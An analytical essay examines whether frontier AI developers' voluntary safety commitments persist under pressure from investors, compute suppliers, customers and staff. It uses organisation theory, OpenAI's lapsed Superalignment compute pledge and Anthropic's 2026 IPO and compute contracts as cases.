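# Stakeholder power and the persistence of safety commitments at frontier AI developers

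## What developers have promised and how to tell whether a promise lasts

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable AI models or ones close to them. Since 2023 most of them have made safety commitments, which are public statements that they will do or avoid something specific to reduce harm from their systems. Nearly all of these began as voluntary promises, though California and the European Union now attach legal duties to some of them. The promises still matter. Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, compared six ways of governing AI, from rules on sentencing software in American courts to the developers' own promises. He judged that the promises had the weakest design of the six but were the mechanism in operation for the most capable systems.

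Keeping a safety promise can become expensive. A company whose safeguards aren't ready may have to hold back a product while its rivals sell theirs. The decision to keep or break the promise could then rest with investors, suppliers of computing power, customers, staff, governments, rival developers, or the founders and trustees who hold legal control. Working out which of them decides requires a fairly strict definition of a lasting promise.

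### The main developers

A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The Foundation's holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026) puts the Foundation's stake at 26% and Microsoft's at 27%, though later share sales may have diluted both. Amazon has roughly 5%, according to a Financial Times report cited in Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*.

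Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its filing projected that Amazon would own 14.7% and Google 13.7%, generally without votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). The founders and a separate trust hold the controlling votes. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, Google's parent company. Meta is publicly traded, and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, holds most of the votes. xAI is part of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company.

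### Four kinds of promise

The most elaborate promises appear in safety frameworks, published policies in which a developer commits to specific safeguards once a model reaches certain levels of capability. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how a complete framework would work. The company picks a measurable sign of danger, such as how much a model helps a novice plan a biological attack, and sets the level at which it becomes alarming. It then states how strong its safeguards must be once a model reaches that level. If the company can't supply those safeguards, it pauses development or release until it can. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are attempts at this. The wider push came at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI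 and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Twelve companies had published frameworks by the end of 2025.

Other promises are about money, staff or computing power. The best-known example is OpenAI's 2023 pledge to devote a fifth of its computing power to long-term safety research.

In 2023 the White House secured a package of eight voluntary commitments from AI companies, much of it about testing and publishing. According to Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, seven companies signed in July 2023 (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. They promised to "red-team" their models, which means having people attack a model to find dangerous behaviour, and to report publicly what the models can do, where they fail and what the safety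 tests found. They also promised to secure model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy and run), share information, reward outsiders who report flaws, label AI-made content, research societal risks, and work on large social problems.

Finally there are limits on use. Anthropic's terms, for example, forbid customers to design weapons with Claude.

Different kinds of promises become burdensome at different times. A pledge of resources costs money from the first day. A threshold demands little until a model crosses it, possibly after the people who wrote it have left, and then the company may have to give up a product launch. Testing and publishing remain fairly easy unless a test reveals something the company would rather keep quiet. A limit on use becomes difficult to keep when a large customer wants a prohibited use.

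### OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023) announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment research, would lead it. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. Compute means processing capacity, mostly specialised chips, and the teams inside a developer compete for it.

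The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever left, Leike resigned two days later, and OpenAI dissolved the group of about 25 people. Goldman (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that the company would fold it into broader research efforts. A few days later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cited half a dozen people familiar with the team in reporting that it had never received anything close to the promised amount. The team drew on the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassessed every quarter, and executives routinely refused its requests for extra chips between budgets. Leike had already written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment.

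The wording gave OpenAI a lot of discretion. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether the pledge meant 20% every year, 5% a year for four years, or a percent or two at first and the bulk at the end. The 20% also applied only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, which becomes a smaller share of the total as the company buys more chips. And OpenAI had dedicated the compute to the problem, expecting many other teams to contribute alongside the new one, its "chief basic research bet". In May 2024 a defender of the company could still have said that three years remained and that other teams' work counted, though that defence looks weak because OpenAI had just dissolved the group it chose for the job. Still, the case against OpenAI rests on anonymous people, some of whom may have been on the losing side of an internal argument.

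Kahn's sources also differed on when the chip shortage began, which matters for the question of who decides. Five of them said that access to chips got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board, with Sutskever's vote, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and a staff revolt brought him back. Sutskever had been the only person on the team with enough standing to win the argument over compute. On that account, the team lost its ability to defend the pledge because of a fight over control of the company. Another source said the team had been short of chips from the outset, which could also be true and would mean that other uses of the chips were already taking priority while Sutskever was still in place.

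### Five outcomes

Persistence is whether a commitment still binds, in its original substance, once keeping it has become costly. The possible outcomes are these:

| Outcome | What the company does | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Kept at a cost | Complies, and gives up something it wanted | It holds back a finished model because the safeguards aren't ready |
| Kept at no cost | Complies, and would probably have done the same anyway | It publishes what its new model can do |
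| Reworded | Keeps the commitment's name and weakens the duty | "Will pause" becomes "may consider pausing" |
| Dropped openly | Announces that the commitment no longer applies | It withdraws a limit on military use and says so |
| Lapsed silently | Stops complying, or never starts, and makes no announcement | OpenAI's 20% pledge, if Kahn's sources are right |

The borders blur in places: Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its promise to pause development sits somewhere between rewording and open withdrawal.

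Whether a developer keeps a promise reveals much about who holds power only when keeping it requires a sacrifice. If a developer promises to describe each new model's abilities and then does so, customers get a description they want, investors have no objection, and the marketing department would have written it anyway. Every theory of who runs the company predicts this result, so it can't favour any of them. When keeping a promise means losing a big contract or a six-month lead, stakeholders' interests conflict, and what the company does next is some evidence of whose interests counted.

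Stakeholder power also affects promises before any visible clash. A company that expects its backers to object may word a promise so that it never constrains what the company does, or may not make the promise at all. Looking only at clashes misses this, so the wording of promises matters as well as whether they last.

### What the scoring studies measured

Wang and colleagues examined whether the 16 companies that signed the White House commitments had kept them. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and counted only evidence that the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, not leaks or press reports. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 75.6% of them, and settled the rest in discussion with their co-authors.

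OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Amazon and Meta each scored 66.7%, and Apple scored lowest at 13.3%. The mean was 53.3%. Companies did worst on the security of model weights, where the average is 17% in the paper's abstract and 23% in its results. The two averages differ only because Palantir has no points in one count and full marks in the other.

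Some of the points were easy to earn. Fourteen of the 16 companies got full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images, in many cases because they had no model that produced either. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. OpenAI earned the point for advancing AI safety research on evidence up to December 2024, seven months after it dissolved the Superalignment team. OpenAI did publish safety research, so the point isn't a mistake, but a yes-or-no indicator is far too coarse to show that the promised fifth of the compute was missing.

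Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that assesses AI companies' risk management, scored 12 safety frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They assessed the documents, not the companies' conduct. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A framework that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could write much stronger commitments using practices that already exist. The criteria are demanding, and one of the people who proposed them is also an author of the evaluation. The team acknowledges that low scores may be natural in such a young field.

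The findings on wording are more useful than the totals for judging whether a promise lasts. For big decisions such as a pause, most companies keep their discretion with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate". Several measure acceptable risk against what competitors are doing. None scored as high as 25% on stating how much risk it will tolerate. A promise worded this loosely is hard to break, so its survival is weak evidence that it constrains the company. Some revisions also appear to have weakened earlier commitments, and outsiders can't easily tell sensible adaptation from retreat without a log of the changes and the reasons for them.

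Neither set of scores establishes what caused the differences between companies. Wang and colleagues found that members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier safety, averaged 74.4% against 40.7% for everyone else, and that the July 2023 signatories averaged 69.0% against 44.6% for the September group. The association or early pressure from the White House might explain these gaps, but there are other possible explanations. The Forum's members are also among the largest and most closely watched developers, with more people to write documentation, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices simply fitted the commitments better. Nobody knows what these companies would have done had they promised nothing. Scores from a single date also can't show whether a promise lasts, because that requires checking it at least twice, after keeping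 the promise has become harder as well as before. Rost's six cases are too few to tell whether oversight of frontier developers is weak because their models are so capable or because the companies designed it to be voluntary.

It is hard to tell whether a developer is keeping its promises, partly because few people can see what happens inside the company. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) points out that the people who implement a framework know whether the company follows it, but customers, governments, rival developers and often even senior managers and the board do not. The paper proposes that an independent reviewer check, and by 2025 Anthropic and G42, a developer in Abu Dhabi, had committed to commissioning such reviews. Even a clean review would establish only that a company complies with its framework, which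 could require very little and be inadequate to the danger.

### What each group can give or withhold

A group that can't see a broken promise can't punish it. A group that can see it still needs something the company wants.

Investors supply capital, and they can refuse the next round of funding, sell their shares or, if the shares carry votes, help replace directors. Compute suppliers provide the chips and data centres on which developers train and run their models, and they can raise prices, delay delivery or serve another buyer first. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion.

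One company can fill several of these roles. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic, and they also rent it chips, resell its models and sell competing AI (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). A shareholder in that position might want a safety promise kept because a disaster would wreck the value of its stake, but also want it dropped because keeping it could delay a model the shareholder would resell.

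Customers can take their business to a rival, and how much that threatens a developer depends on how much of its revenue comes from a few of them. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none accounted for more than a tenth, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

Employees have scarce skills and know what happens inside the company. They can resign, refuse work, or tell outsiders what they know, though speaking out is risky. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or vested shares. At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements allowed the company to take back equity from former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about that provision and that the company was changing it.

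Regulators can grant or refuse access to a market, demand information and impose fines, and governments can also buy or decline to buy a company's products. The affected public, which includes people who never use the products, has the least bargaining power. It can withhold political consent, sue, or badly damage a company's reputation, but for most of this it depends on legislators, courts, journalists or customers to act on its behalf.

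## The view that suppliers of scarce resources decide

Resource dependence theory holds that those who control resources an organisation needs and can't easily get elsewhere shape what it does. An AI developer relies on outsiders for money, chips and skilled people, and these outsiders may want more than payment in return. If the theory is right, a safety commitment lasts only as long as the developer's most important suppliers and backers want or tolerate it.

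### Where power comes from

The sociologist Richard Emerson set out the core idea in *Power-Dependence Relations* (1962). He measured A's power over B by how much resistance from B A could overcome, and argued that this equals how much B depends on A:

*Power of A over B = dependence of B on A*

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls as B gains other ways of getting it. A developer that needs a million chips and has ten willing sellers depends only moderately on each of them. If nine of them drop out, the tenth gains power over the developer even if its own behavior hasn't changed.

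Emerson defines power by what a party *could* do. A supplier can therefore have a lot of power and never use it, because the developer adjusts its plans in advance. So the lack of any recorded threat doesn't show that suppliers are weak. It also makes the theory harder to disprove, since a developer that gives way quietly looks much like one that did what it wanted.

Emerson described four ways an unequal relationship between a stronger party, A, and a weaker party, B, can become more equal. B can want less of what A has, or find another source. B can also give A more reasons to value the relationship, or join with A's other customers so that A has nobody else to deal with.

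Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied this to whole organisations in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978). In their account, an organisation's dependence on an outsider has three parts. The first is the importance of the resource, meaning how much of it the organisation uses and whether the organisation could keep going without it. Electricity is a small part of an office's costs, but the office closes if the power fails. The second is discretion over how the resource is allocated and used. An outsider might own a resource but have little discretion over it because a contract or a regulator has already settled who receives it. The third is concentration of control, or how few others could supply the same thing.

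Pfeffer and Salancik also listed conditions under which an organisation will probably obey an outsider's demand. In plain words:

1. The organisation knows about the demand.
2. It gets something from the outsider.
3. That resource is critical or important to its work.
4. The outsider controls access to the resource, and the organisation has no other source.
5. The organisation doesn't control anything that the outsider critically needs.
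6. The outsider can see whether the organisation has complied.
7. Complying wouldn't conflict with the demands of others on whom the organisation depends.
8. The organisation can't influence what the outsider asks for.
9. It is able to do what the outsider asks.
10. It wants to survive.

Not all ten have to hold. Obedience becomes more likely as more of them do.

Suppose a cloud company wants a developer to release a finished model that the developer would hold back under its safety rules. The developer needs the cloud company's chips, it could release the model tomorrow, and everyone would see whether it had. The fifth and seventh conditions are doubtful, because the cloud company may need the developer as a customer, and the developer's staff, other customers or regulators may want the model held back. Much of the disagreement about who controls AI developers concerns how far those two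 conditions fail.

### Power imbalance and mutual dependence

Tiziana Casciaro and Mikołaj Piskorski pointed out in *Power Imbalance, Mutual Dependence, and Constraint Absorption* (2005) that the older theory had run two different quantities together. Power imbalance is the difference between the two parties' dependence on each other, and mutual dependence is the sum:

*Power imbalance = |dependence of A on B − dependence of B on A|*

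*Mutual dependence = dependence of A on B + dependence of B on A*

Suppose each party's dependence on the other is scored from 0 to 1. A developer at 0.9 and a supplier at 0.8 have the same imbalance, 0.1, as a developer at 0.2 and a supplier at 0.1. But their mutual dependence, the sum of the two scores, is 1.7, compared with 0.3 for the second pair. Either member of the first pair could seriously damage the other but would suffer for it, while the second pair could end their relationship without much trouble.

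Casciaro and Piskorski tested the distinction between mutual dependence and power imbalance on mergers between American public companies in different industries from 1985 to 2000. Mutual dependence made mergers more likely, while power imbalance made them less likely. They explain the second result by arguing that a stronger party already enjoys good terms and has little reason to give them up by merging. The distinction also applies to safety commitments, though these are very different from mergers. A supplier that has invested heavily in a developer has a strong reason to care what the developer does, but little credibility if it threatens to leave.

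### How organisations respond to pressure

Organisations can reduce their dependence on a supplier by buying it or by making the resource themselves. Looser arrangements include joint ventures, long-term contracts, and giving an important outsider a seat on the board so that it has a stake in the company's success. Some companies lobby for rules that favour them, or appoint executives whom their backers trust. Companies can also stockpile the resource, which for one that needs capital means holding cash.

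Christine Oliver's *Strategic Responses to Institutional Processes* (1991) describes five responses to outside pressure, ordered from least to most resistant. The last column applies them to a developer with a backer who dislikes one of its safety promises.

| Response | What the organisation does | What a developer might do |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiescence | Complies | Withdraws the promise |
| Compromise | Bargains, or complies in part | Narrows the promise to fewer models |
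| Avoidance | Hides its non-compliance, or escapes the pressure | Finds a different backer |
| Defiance | Refuses openly | Delays the launch and loses the money |
| Manipulation | Tries to change the demand or the party making it | Persuades the backer that an accident would cost it more than a delay |

A developer usually faces several groups at once, so it can acquiesce to one and avoid another. It might drop a safeguard in practice to please its backers while keeping the policy on paper for everyone else. Organisation theorists call this decoupling, and OpenAI's 20% pledge would be an example if Kahn's sources are right.

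The theory has decent empirical support, though mostly on a narrower question. *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory* (2013), a meta-analysis by Johannes Drees and Pursey Heugens, combined more than 150 earlier results. Organisations that depended more on others formed more alliances, joint ventures, shared directorships and mergers, and these arrangements tended to go with greater autonomy and legitimacy. This supports the claim that companies try to manage their dependence, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a company that remains dependent will give up a public promise when a supplier wants it to.

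### Why only profit-maximisers would stay at the frontier

Some writers on AI safety have used this reasoning to argue that nobody should expect much from developers' own promises. Roughly, they argue that a developer must stay at the frontier to have any influence over advanced AI, because the frontier is where it learns how the strongest models behave and where the best researchers want to work. Staying there takes enormous amounts of compute, which only large technology companies and a few very large investors can pay for. On this view, these funders have to justify the spending to their own shareholders, and they won't put billions into a model if they think the developer might refuse, for altruistic reasons, to sell it. They could fund a less scrupulous rival or their own laboratory instead. A developer that wants the money must therefore behave as though it were maximising profit, whatever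 its founders believe.

In the strongest form of the argument, backers influence developers without giving orders. They choose the developers that look most likely to earn a return, and the rest fall behind. The remaining developers know this and avoid making promises that would frighten their backers. Employees know it too, and may not raise proposals that management would reject. Under these conditions, a safety framework could last for years simply because it never conflicted with the backers' interests.

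Proponents accept that profit and safety often align, because customers want reliable models and work that makes a model follow instructions better also makes it easier to sell. They argue that the two conflict when being first to market is worth so much that a company will take larger risks to get there, or when an outsider tries to impose a limit. They cite as evidence Altman's brief removal from OpenAI, when Microsoft was ready within days to hire him and most of the staff.

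The weakest step in the argument is its proponents' suggestion that a listed company might breach its duty to shareholders by funding a developer that could withhold a finished product. American courts give directors a lot of room for business judgement, and Amazon and Google did invest billions in Anthropic, a public benefit corporation. This is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Proponents could reply that Amazon and Google expected the public purpose never to cost them money. The investments are consistent with either view, so they can't settle whether such funding might breach the duty.

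It remains disputed whether backers want safety promises broken when keeping them becomes expensive, and whether backers could carry out a threat without losing more than they were willing to lose. The first isn't obvious for a backer who would lose a great deal in a disaster. Anthropic's accounts bear mostly on the second.

### Anthropic's compute bill

Compute is clearly an important resource for Anthropic. The prospectus for its initial public offering shows that it spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.29 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). The company also told investors that demand for advanced AI would be "limited principally by the availability of compute".

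That remark comes from a confidential draft that Reuters reported on in September, in CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. The draft listed commitments of $111.1 billion to Google, $31.4 billion to Microsoft and up to $84.5 billion to SpaceX. In the amended prospectus of 2 November, these had risen to $121.3 billion for Google, $44.9 billion for Microsoft and $120.5 billion for SpaceX, according to Infobae's *Anthropic se comprometió a gastar USD 895.000 millones en centros de datos* (2026). The total was $895.4 billion, nearly all of it for data centres and chips. A later filing raised it to about $900.9 billion, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Share Price* (2026).

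Seven suppliers account for most of the November total. The shares below are percentages of the seven suppliers' combined $643.8 billion.

| Supplier | Commitment | Share | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | About $161.2 billion | 25.0% | Five-year leases, starting in stages |
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | 18.8% | July 2033 |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 18.7% | 2029 |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | 17.1% | April 2036 |
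| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | 7.0% | May 2033 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | 6.9% | 2033 |
| Lambda | About $41.3 billion | 6.4% | 2034 |

Nscale and Lambda are smaller companies that rent out Nvidia chips, and their deals total about $86 billion. The table leaves out a supply agreement with the chipmaker AMD, which has no fixed dollar amount but which Anthropic expects to exceed $20 billion. The remaining $250 billion or so of the total presumably covers other deals, some of which Anthropic mentioned without describing.

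A standard way to measure concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. It squares each supplier's percentage share and adds the results:

*H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²*

Anthropic's seven suppliers score about 1,760 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of market concentration, the same as 5.7 suppliers of equal size would. A single supplier with all the business would score 10,000. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, US competition authorities treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so Anthropic's suppliers fall just below that threshold.

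The score depends heavily on which companies count as separate suppliers. Broadcom's leases are for TPUs, AI chips that Google designs and Broadcom produces. Counting the two companies together because they rely on the same chip family gives a combined share of 44% and an index of about 2,700. All the suppliers also share a bottleneck in chip manufacturing. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reported Anthropic's warning that most of the world's advanced chip manufacturing is in Taiwan, mainly at one company, TSMC. Spreading orders across more cloud companies does little to reduce that dependence.

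Dollar totals can also mislead about which supplier matters most. The SpaceX contract is much shorter than Amazon's, and at full delivery Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, more than it would pay any other supplier. Amazon is fourth in the table, but Anthropic calls Amazon's cloud its "primary cloud provider and training partner". The table measures the size of each relationship, and Pfeffer and Salancik would also consider how quickly Anthropic could replace each supplier.

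Anthropic could replace some of its suppliers, at a cost. It has written software that spreads its work across four families of chips. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity* (2026), summarising Fortune, describes this as partly a way to depend less on any single supplier. Anthropic has also begun leasing capacity more directly, with outside partners providing the buildings, power and operations. When demand outran its contracted capacity, it bought $5 billion of short-term compute at much higher prices than in its long-term contracts, Infobae reported. A supplier that cut Anthropic off would therefore do it real harm, but the company would probably face higher costs and delays before its survival was threatened.

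### Who could walk away

A large purchase commitment reduces a developer's freedom, but it doesn't necessarily give the supplier more power. Anthropic's long contracts oblige it to pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft even for capacity it doesn't use, and it can leave only if the supplier seriously breaches the agreement. Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b* describes a clause that makes Anthropic pay Amazon the difference if it spends less than the minimum. But a supplier under a long contract also loses some discretion, because it has already promised the capacity. Reuters described the Broadcom leases as non-cancellable by either side except in a default. Under resource dependence theory, suppliers should have more influence when a contract is up for renewal or a developer needs extra capacity quickly. SpaceX should also have more influence, because it can leave on 90 days' notice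 from early 2027.

The suppliers also have a lot to lose. At the offering price, Amazon's shares in Anthropic were worth about $159 billion and Alphabet's about $149 billion, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO Listing LIVE Updates* (2026). Each holding is worth more than the minimum Anthropic has promised to pay that company for compute over seven to ten years. A cloud company that crippled Anthropic to win a dispute over a safety rule would badly damage its own investment.

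Broadcom is in a similar position for a different reason. Under a $63 billion deal announced in October, banks and the investment firm Blackstone will finance a new company that buys Broadcom equipment and leases it to Anthropic. *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments* (UA.News, 2026), citing Fortune, reports that Broadcom must cover up to about $43 billion of the loss if Anthropic stops paying. A credit analyst quoted there said TPUs would be harder than Nvidia's chips to lease to another customer because fewer customers use them. In Casciaro and Piskorski's terms, Anthropic and its biggest suppliers have very high mutual dependence. The imbalance between them is probably smaller than the headline commitments suggest, though Amazon, Google and Microsoft have other large businesses and Anthropic doesn't.

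Some of the money comes with conditions, which is where the profit-maximiser argument looks strongest. Amazon agreed to provide up to $15 billion, in instalments of $5 billion that depend on Anthropic reaching set levels of computing capacity. Broadcom agreed to take up to $42 billion of convertible notes (loans it can turn into shares) to help cover lease payments. The notes normally carry 9% interest, but if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, the rate rises to 13% and Broadcom can convert the notes at 85% of the market price.

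The higher rate would cost about $1.7 billion more a year on the full $42 billion. Conversion at a discount would give Broadcom shares worth roughly $49 billion in exchange for $42 billion of debt. Neither would ruin a borrower whose annualized revenue was about $81 billion by the end of October. But even if nobody at Broadcom objected to a safety policy, the policy could delay a model and reduce revenue enough to miss the clause's revenue condition, which would make borrowing more expensive.

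### Customers and cash

Anthropic's customers are far less concentrated than its suppliers. The five largest bring in about 25% of revenue, and none brings in more than 10%. These figures cap the concentration index at 500, the score if twenty customers each brought in 5%. The true score must be far lower, since more than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, according to Financial Express. In 2025 two customers accounted for 12% each, according to ITPro's *What enterprises can learn from Anthropic's IPO prospectus about vendor dependency* (2026), so Anthropic's dependence on any one buyer has fallen.

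Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to a Bloomberg report in Hindustan Times, *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). At least one of the three must account for 16% or more, so the 10% limit can only apply to end customers. Those customers could buy from Anthropic directly, but they already have accounts, contracts and staff trained on a particular cloud. Anthropic warned investors that the cloud companies could favour their own models. That ability gives the cloud companies a second kind of leverage, and a stronger position on revenue than any customer has.

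Investors as a group looked much weaker at the end of 2026. Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Its share sale raised another $91.6 billion before fees, according to Ekonomist's *Dev halka arzın ardından gözler yapay zeka şirketinin hisselerinde* (2026). That brought the total to about $224 billion, before the last quarter's income and spending. Planned private share sales to Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and others could add $26 billion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Investors had asked for nearly seven times as many shares as Anthropic was offering. By Emerson's rule, a company with that many willing backers doesn't depend much on any one of them.

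Anthropic's cash won't last at the planned rate of spending. Of the $895.4 billion, about $70 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026, which Anthropic could pay three times over from its cash. About $447 billion falls due before the end of 2030, or twice its cash. Anthropic will have to find the difference from sales, lenders or shareholders, unless it avoids some of the $213.8 billion that depends on termination rights or on conditions such as financing and permits. Tom's Hardware estimated that the five largest deals alone would cost an average of $103 billion a year once delivered, more than Anthropic's annual revenue at October's pace. The company is in effect relying on rapid growth. If growth slows, it will need outside money most urgently, and a safety promise that reduces sales would be hardest to keep.

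### Which promises should fail first

Resource dependence theory predicts that developers will struggle to keep safety commitments that use up a scarce resource or reduce the income that pays for it, unless another party that can withhold a resource they need wants those commitments kept.

On this view, pledges of compute for safety research should be the first that companies abandon. Fulfilling them takes chips that a company could use to train products or serve customers, and no important supplier loses anything if the pledge lapses. Outsiders also can't easily check whether a company is keeping its pledge. Tom's Hardware noted that Anthropic manages its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and doesn't disclose how it divides it among training, research and customers. Such a pledge would probably end through many small budget decisions and without an announcement,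 as OpenAI's appears to have ended.

Under this theory, promises to pause development or hold back a model should be the next to weaken, once a model reaches the threshold. Anthropic would still have to pay for compute during a pause, and at the rate due over the year from September 2026, six months of payments would total about $35 billion. That figure overstates the cost of a pause in one way, because Anthropic has more demand than it can serve and could use some idle training chips for paying customers. The bigger loss would come later, if rivals released better models and took the revenue Anthropic needs to pay for its compute contracts. Because staff, customers and governments may still value the promise, the theory suggests that a developer would reword it before openly abandoning it.

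On this view, whether a developer keeps a limit on use is likely to depend on who wants the forbidden use. An ordinary corporate customer that provides 3% of the developer's revenue has little chance of changing the rules for everyone. A government has a better chance because it can also grant permits, restrict exports or close a market. One of the three cloud companies that resell the product would also have a better chance than an ordinary customer.

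Commitments to test models, publish the results and protect model weights against theft should last longest. Testing costs little compared with a training run, and customers want the results. Investors paid for the weights, so they have good reason to insist on security. The low scores that Wang and colleagues gave for weight security don't contradict this, since a company may protect its weights well and publish little about how.

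If suppliers and investors decide whether a company keeps its promises, those promises should weaken shortly before a funding round, a large compute purchase or a contract renewal, and be safer just after the company has raised a lot of cash. Anthropic's position after November 2026 is a fairly good test, because it has more cash than ever and many investors waiting to invest. If it weakens a costly promise in the following months, pressure from investors would be a poor explanation, and its need for compute or fear of its rivals would be a better one.

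## The view that a coalition of constituencies decides

Anthropic relies on several chip suppliers, thousands of customers and a large pool of willing investors, and none of these groups fully controls it. The strategic constituencies model fits this situation better than resource dependence theory does. A constituency is a group of stakeholders who judge the company by a shared interest. On this model, a company is effective if it satisfies the groups whose support it needs to survive, and a safety commitment lasts while it helps the company keep the support of enough of them.

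### Effective for whom?

The model came out of a dispute among organisation theorists about how to tell whether an organisation is working well. One camp judged an organisation by how well it met its goals. The other, which included Ephraim Yuchtman and Stanley Seashore, judged it by how well it got scarce resources from its environment. Both camps assumed that each organisation had a single correct score.

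Connolly, Conlon and Deutsch dropped that assumption in *Organizational Effectiveness* (1980). They argued that how well an organisation is doing depends on whom one asks, because owners, employees, customers and regulators deal with it for different reasons. They illustrated this with a home heating system run by two people, one acting as the thermostat and the other working the furnace. One could sincerely say that the purpose was to burn as much fuel as possible without overheating the house, and the other that it was to burn as little as possible without letting the house get cold. Watching the system run wouldn't settle which of them was right.

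Connolly and his co-authors also cited a comparison of 110 public agencies by Joseph Molnar and David Rogers (1976), in which three ratings of the same agencies disagreed. Molnar and Rogers blamed conceptual and methodological problems, but Connolly's group replied that raters who want different things should be expected to disagree.

Johannes Pennings and Paul Goodman had given a more political answer in *Toward a Workable Framework* (1977). They argued that groups inside and outside an organisation bargain until some of them form a dominant coalition, the people and groups whose agreement settles what the organisation does. Members may win each other's consent by making concessions on other matters, called side payments. The organisation is effective, in this account, if it meets the standards the coalition has agreed. Some of those standards are goals, which the coalition wants to advance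 as far as it can, and others are constraints, which the organisation must satisfy whatever else it does.

A safety commitment could be a constraint or one goal among several. If everyone in a developer's coalition accepts that a model must not help people build biological weapons, the commitment works as a constraint, and the members argue only about revenue and speed. If they treat safety as a goal, a large enough gain in another goal can outweigh it.

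Raymond Zammuto, in *A Comparison of Multiple Constituency Models of Organizational Effectiveness* (1984), asked whose judgement should count and found that theorists had answered in four ways. Connolly and colleagues declined to rank the groups. Pennings and Goodman gave the most weight to the powerful. Michael Keeley, borrowing from the philosopher John Rawls, gave priority to the participants with the most cause for regret. Zammuto himself had earlier asked whether an organisation could keep satisfying people as their preferences and its circumstances changed. Each answer rests on a value judgement, which more data about the organisation can't supply. Connolly and colleagues, for instance, were uneasy about Keeley's rule because it would condemn any prison whose prisoners were dissatisfied.

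Salancik (1984), in *A Single Value Function for Evaluating Organizations with Multiple Constituencies*, argued that one could avoid the choice by evaluating an organisation's outcomes by how they relate to each other, without relying on what its constituents prefer. AI safety badly needs a similar method, because every constituency could be content with a safeguard that doesn't work. But anyone who wants to predict what a company will do, rather than judge it, needs the version of the model that weights groups by power.

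### How the model differs from resource dependence

In resource dependence theory, a group's influence comes from the resources it controls. The constituencies model leaves the source of influence open, so a court or a campaign group can matter even if it supplies nothing. Connolly and his co-authors treated Yuchtman and Seashore's approach, a close relative of resource dependence, as a special case in which suppliers' opinions get the most weight. They treated the dominant coalition as another special case, and thought researchers should check whether a given organisation has one.

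Suppose a cloud company dislikes a developer's promise to hold back risky models. A resource dependence theorist would ask how badly the developer needs that company's chips. A constituency theorist would also ask who would leave if the developer weakened the promise, and whether the developer could placate the cloud company another way, such as with a longer contract. If the research staff and a government department would both object to weakening the promise, it might survive even though the developer's most important supplier opposes it.

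The theories overlap, since Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions for obedience also allow for conflicting demands, but some cases would help distinguish them. If a developer gives way to one critical supplier while most other groups object, that favours resource dependence. The constituencies model fits better if the developer refuses even though it has no replacement supplier in sight.

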